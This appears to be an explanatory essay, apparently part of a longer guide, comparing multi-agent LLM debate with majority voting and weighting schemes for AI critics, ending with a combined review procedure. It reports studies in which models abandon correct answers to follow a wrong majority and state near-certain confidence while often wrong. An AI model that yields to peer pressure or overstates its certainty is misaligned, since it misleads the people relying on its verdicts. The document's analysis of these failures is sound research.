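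The result assumes that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the peers it hears from. If the peer in the example were right 90 percent of the time, the agent's expected belief would rise to 3.9/6, or 0.65. If the peer were right 30 percent of the time, it would fall to 0.55.

A more important assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a proof has no more effect than a guess. The theorem therefore shows that debate doesn't help agents that only count. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models do more than that. Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts, but it would also stay flat if the effects of good and bad arguments cancelled out.

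They also tried two ways to keep agents from abandoning right answers. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the majority. In the other, agents switched to the majority's answer 30 percent of the time. Both raised Qwen's average after two rounds to 76.3 percent, close to the vote's 76.9, but they did this by making agents follow the majority more, which works against a correct minority.

### Conditions under which debate can win

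A rival theory by Hu and colleagues gives conditions under which debate beats a vote. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) describe it and try to reconcile the two theories in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. In Hu's theory, each model's answers reflect a hidden idea of what the question is about. Given that idea, the answers don't depend on one another, so each is separate evidence. If at least one of the first answers fits the correct idea better than any wrong one, debate can spread it. Under some further technical conditions, the final answer is then more likely to be right than the initial vote.

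The independence condition is hard to satisfy because models share many errors and copy one another. But the two theories are compatible. As Yoa and colleagues point out, debate is neutral when all the agents are equally well informed, and it can help when one has something the others lack.

Their own method starts with one model and consults others, one at a time, only if the probabilities the first model gave to the words of its answer suggest that it was unsure. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the method scored 87.2 percent on 500 competition mathematics problems, compared with 86.4 percent for a vote over seven answers and 74.8 percent for ordinary debate. It solved only four more problems than the vote, but it used about a fifth as many tokens as the vote and a tenth as many as debate.

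Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried two ways to make debate better than neutral. One was to start with more varied answers. They sampled ten answers and kept five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. If eight of the ten were A, one was B and one was C, both B and C would enter the debate. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions on which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79 to 91 percent. Debate from these starting points beat a majority vote in 11 of 16 comparisons.

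The other was to give confident answers more weight. In the example above, suppose a peer's right answer adds 1.5 to the count and its wrong answer adds only 0.5, because the peer is less confident when it is wrong. The expected belief then rises from 0.6 to about 0.63. If the peer were equally confident in both cases, the expected belief would stay at 0.6, however much weight its answers got.

Zhu and colleagues had to train the models to give useful confidence scores and to take other agents' scores into account. With both changes, debate beat the vote in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. But the comparison favours debate, because five rounds among five agents take at least 25 responses and the vote used five. It also doesn't show how well the trained models would have done in a vote without debating.

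Debate seems to help most in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), which uses logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth, knaves who always lie, and spies who may do either. Three agents first proposed a role for every character, then discussed the characters one by one. The share of puzzles solved rose from 17 to 69 percent for puzzles with four characters and from 3 to 36 percent for those with eight. But the discussion also gave the agents far more room to reason than their first proposals did, and a stronger model, GPT-5, broke ties. Without a comparison to a vote that used the same amount of computation, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from exchanging arguments.

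### How models yield to a majority

A model that yields to one user's objection may also yield to several peers. Wu and colleagues looked at cases where an agent and the majority were both wrong about a character. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended the round with the right answer in 34.4 percent of these cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one team, in only 3.6 percent. When the majority was right, every model kept the right answer more than 97 percent of the time. The rare corrections made against a wrong majority were the changes most strongly associated with a better final solution.

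Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, put GPT-4o mini and two weaker models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, into groups of three agents. They compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonSenseQA, though many of the changes were small. The largest drop was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0 to 28.0 percent. But a group with one agent from each model rose from 57.8 to 63.4 percent on the same test.

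In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debate with separate revision, where each agent reviews its own answer before the vote. Teams of ten copies of a small model answered hard versions of GSM8K and MMLU. Debate scored lower than separate revision in all six combinations of model and test, and used two to three times as many tokens. With Qwen2.5-7B on the mathematics test, debate scored 58.8 percent, but the team scored 63.2 percent when the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems instead of their peers' arguments.

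Bertalanič and Fortuna report that up to 85.5 percent of agents adopted the most common answer from the previous round, but this figure seems to include agents that already held it. A clearer sign of conformity is the loss of right answers held by a minority. On the hard MMLU questions, at least one Llama agent had the right answer 89.3 percent of the time after the agents revised separately, but only 69.3 percent after they debated. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, since ten agents were choosing among four options.

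Conformity doesn't explain every loss. On the mathematics test, Ministral-3-8B agents abandoned a right answer in 70 percent of cases after reading their peers' reasoning. Separate revision succeeded where debate failed in 100 cases, and in 56 of these most agents had been right at the start. These agents seem to have lost track of the problem more than they gave in to a majority.

Larger or newer models may have the same problem. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5-32B, 96.5 percent of agents agreed by the last round, and debate still scored below separate revision. A reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, changed only 2 to 6 percent of its answers in each round. Debate raised its accuracy on 100 hard MMLU questions from 86 to 90 percent but slightly lowered it on the mathematics test.

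#### Two mixed teams with opposite results

Bertalanič and Fortuna also tried teams with five agents from each of two models. On the mathematics test, a Qwen and Llama team scored 33.7 percent after debate, compared with 58.8 percent for an all-Qwen team. A Llama and Ministral team scored 62.0 percent, compared with 39.3 percent for an all-Llama team and 20.7 percent for an all-Ministral team.

Debate can't explain most of the first result, since the Qwen and Llama team scored only 35.0 percent without debate. In the first round, at least one of the team's ten agents was right on just 19.3 percent of the problems, though a single Qwen agent had averaged 25.6 percent in the main experiment. The mixed team may have had harder problems, or the set-up may have differed in some other way.

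Debate seems to have helped the Llama and Ministral team, because the team scored only 50.0 percent with separate revision. On MMLU, however, the team did worse than Ministral alone. Each mixed team ran only once, on 100 questions per test, so these results don't show which models work well together.

### Equal votes and many copies of one model

An equal vote takes little computation, needs no record of past performance and has performed well compared with debate. It works best when the critics are about equally good and make different mistakes. It is much less accurate when most of the critics are weak. On MMLU, GPT-4o mini scored 82.6 percent by itself, but a vote between it and two Mistral agents scored 65.8 percent.

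Giving each copy of a model its own vote causes a different problem. Suppose models A and B are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, with independent errors. If four copies of A vote with one of B, and the copies always agree, A's answer always wins. B then has no influence, and the vote is 80 percent accurate, the same as A alone. On 16 percent of the questions, B is right but loses four to one, even though the extra copies of A add no information.

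With one vote per model, A and B tie on the 32 percent of questions where they disagree. These ties are useful because they show which questions to check. If someone could settle every tie correctly, accuracy would rise to 96 percent.

Copies of a model don't always agree, and a vote among them can remove some random errors, so it makes sense to combine their answers into one verdict and count it once. Giving each company one vote wouldn't make the votes independent, because models from different companies also share many errors.

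Giving each copy of a model an equal vote fails Longino's condition, because running more copies doesn't make the model more competent. Giving each model one vote is fairer, but it still ignores differences in competence.

### Weighting by measured accuracy

If critics make independent errors, there is a standard formula for the best weights. For a question with K options, and assuming that each wrong option is equally likely, a critic with accuracy p gets the weight

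log[p(K − 1) / (1 − p)].

On four-option MMLU questions, the models' individual scores reported by Wynn and colleagues give GPT-4o mini a weight of 2.66, Llama 1.32 and Mistral 0.44. Llama and Mistral have a combined weight of 1.76, so GPT-4o mini wins every disagreement. The weighted vote would score 82.6 percent, compared with 57.8 percent for an equal vote and 63.4 percent after debate.

The formula improves accuracy here by making the other two models irrelevant. Tempered equality allows a weaker critic to have less weight, but a critic that can never affect the result has no real authority. The weaker critic could also be right about something the stronger model missed. One answer is to use the weights to choose between verdicts but require a reply to every specific objection, whichever critic made it.

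The weights should come from a test of how well each model criticises this kind of work. Overall accuracy can be misleading, because the best critic often depends on the type of error. The formula also gives related models too much weight, because it treats their shared errors as independent.

### Weighting by stated confidence

Stated confidence can be a poor basis for weighting critics, although it lets each critic's weight change from question to question. In the teams of Bertalanič and Fortuna, 78.5 to 95.6 percent of the agents' first confidence scores were 100 out of 100, and right answers averaged only 1.6 to 4.6 points higher than wrong ones. After debating hard mathematics problems, Ministral agents reported 98.1 percent confidence on average but were right 14.4 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues found that showing agents one another's confidence had no significant effect on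 accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues showed that training can make a model's stated confidence useful. The probabilities a model gives to the words of its answer can also help, if the user has access to them. Yoa and colleagues found that answers were right 85.5 percent of the time when the model gave every word a probability near one, and 50.9 percent of the time when it gave some word a probability below one half.

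Under tempered equality, sounding sure doesn't count as competence. A critic's confidence scores deserve weight only after a test on questions with known answers has shown that higher scores go with fewer errors. Otherwise, the critic that has learned to sound most certain will have the most influence.

### Protecting a correct minority

The simplest protection is to collect every critic's verdict before any of them sees the others'. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that a single round of debate erases the disagreement that verification needs. Saving these first verdicts lets someone see later whether a critic objected and then gave in.

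*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies when a minority answer should override the majority. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions for two rounds and ended with a two-to-one split on 686 of them. The minority was right in 175 of those, about one in four. Always siding with the minority would have lowered accuracy by 19.2 points.

They trained a small classifier, not a language model, to predict from the debate record whether the minority was right. It used 22 features, such as whether the minority kept its position, whether it offered new arguments and how often other agents endorsed each side. GPT-4o also rated the quality of the reasoning. The classifier overturned the majority 48 times and was right 39 times, for a net gain of 1.71 points. When GPT-4o read the debates and decided whether to overturn the majority, it made 70 correct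 changes and 94 harmful ones, for a net loss of 1.37 points.

The gain is modest, and it may be slightly overstated because He and colleagues chose each test's cut-off using the same labelled questions they used to measure the gain. With a single cut-off for all six tests, the gain was 1.08 points. In 136 of the 175 cases where the minority was right, the classifier still let the majority win.

Still, this comes close to tempered equality. A lone critic can win without getting an automatic veto, and the result depends partly on how well it argued. But popularity also affects the result, since the number of endorsements was one of the most influential features. The method also needs enough questions with known answers to train the classifier, and a team reviewing a new kind of work won't have them.

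### Asking an arbiter to decide

An arbiter reads the arguments and chooses between them. Another model can do this, but the results vary. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models exchanged feedback once and a larger third model made the final decision. This beat self-reflection by a single model in 20 of 21 settings. Without the third model, both debaters beat self-reflection in only nine. In *Minority Sentinel*, however, GPT-4o did worse as an arbiter than a plain vote.

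A single judgement by an arbiter may not be reliable either. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) studies debates judged by a separate model or a person. Taking the majority of several judgements by GPT-4 Turbo raised its accuracy by 4 points, and three judgements were enough for a stable result.

The arbiter can also be a person. In the counts from He and colleagues, the majority was right in about 74 percent of the 686 splits, so a person who decided all of them would have to be right more often than that to beat the vote. Someone who was right 90 percent of the time would raise overall accuracy by about 6 points, but would have to make about six decisions for each extra right answer. On about 275 other questions, none of the three models had the right answer, so choosing among their answers could not have helped.

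A human arbiter meets Longino's condition only if their authority comes from competence in the subject and others can question their decision. Being the client or the manager isn't enough to settle a factual dispute. It also seems sensible to show the arbiter the arguments without the vote count or the models' names, since people can follow a majority too.

### Combining the rules in one review

Suppose four copies of model A and one of model B review the library's program for late fees. All four copies of A approve it, but B objects that the $5 limit should apply to each item.

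1. Collect all five verdicts separately and save them.
2. Combine the four copies' verdicts into one, so that A and B disagree one to one. Keep any objection that only one copy raised.
3. Test the objection if possible. Here the case of the two late books settles the matter in B's favour, and the votes no longer count.
4. If no test exists, ask A to answer B's objection, then let B check the answer. Use each model's record on similar work to decide which verdict to accept for now.
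5. Send the dispute to a person if the objection still stands and a mistake would be costly.

This procedure is based on evidence about its parts, but none of these studies tested it as a whole. Before relying on it, a team should test it on their own work against a plain majority vote that uses the same amount of computation. The team should also count how many correct minority objections each method accepts, because two equally accurate methods may differ greatly in how many they reject.
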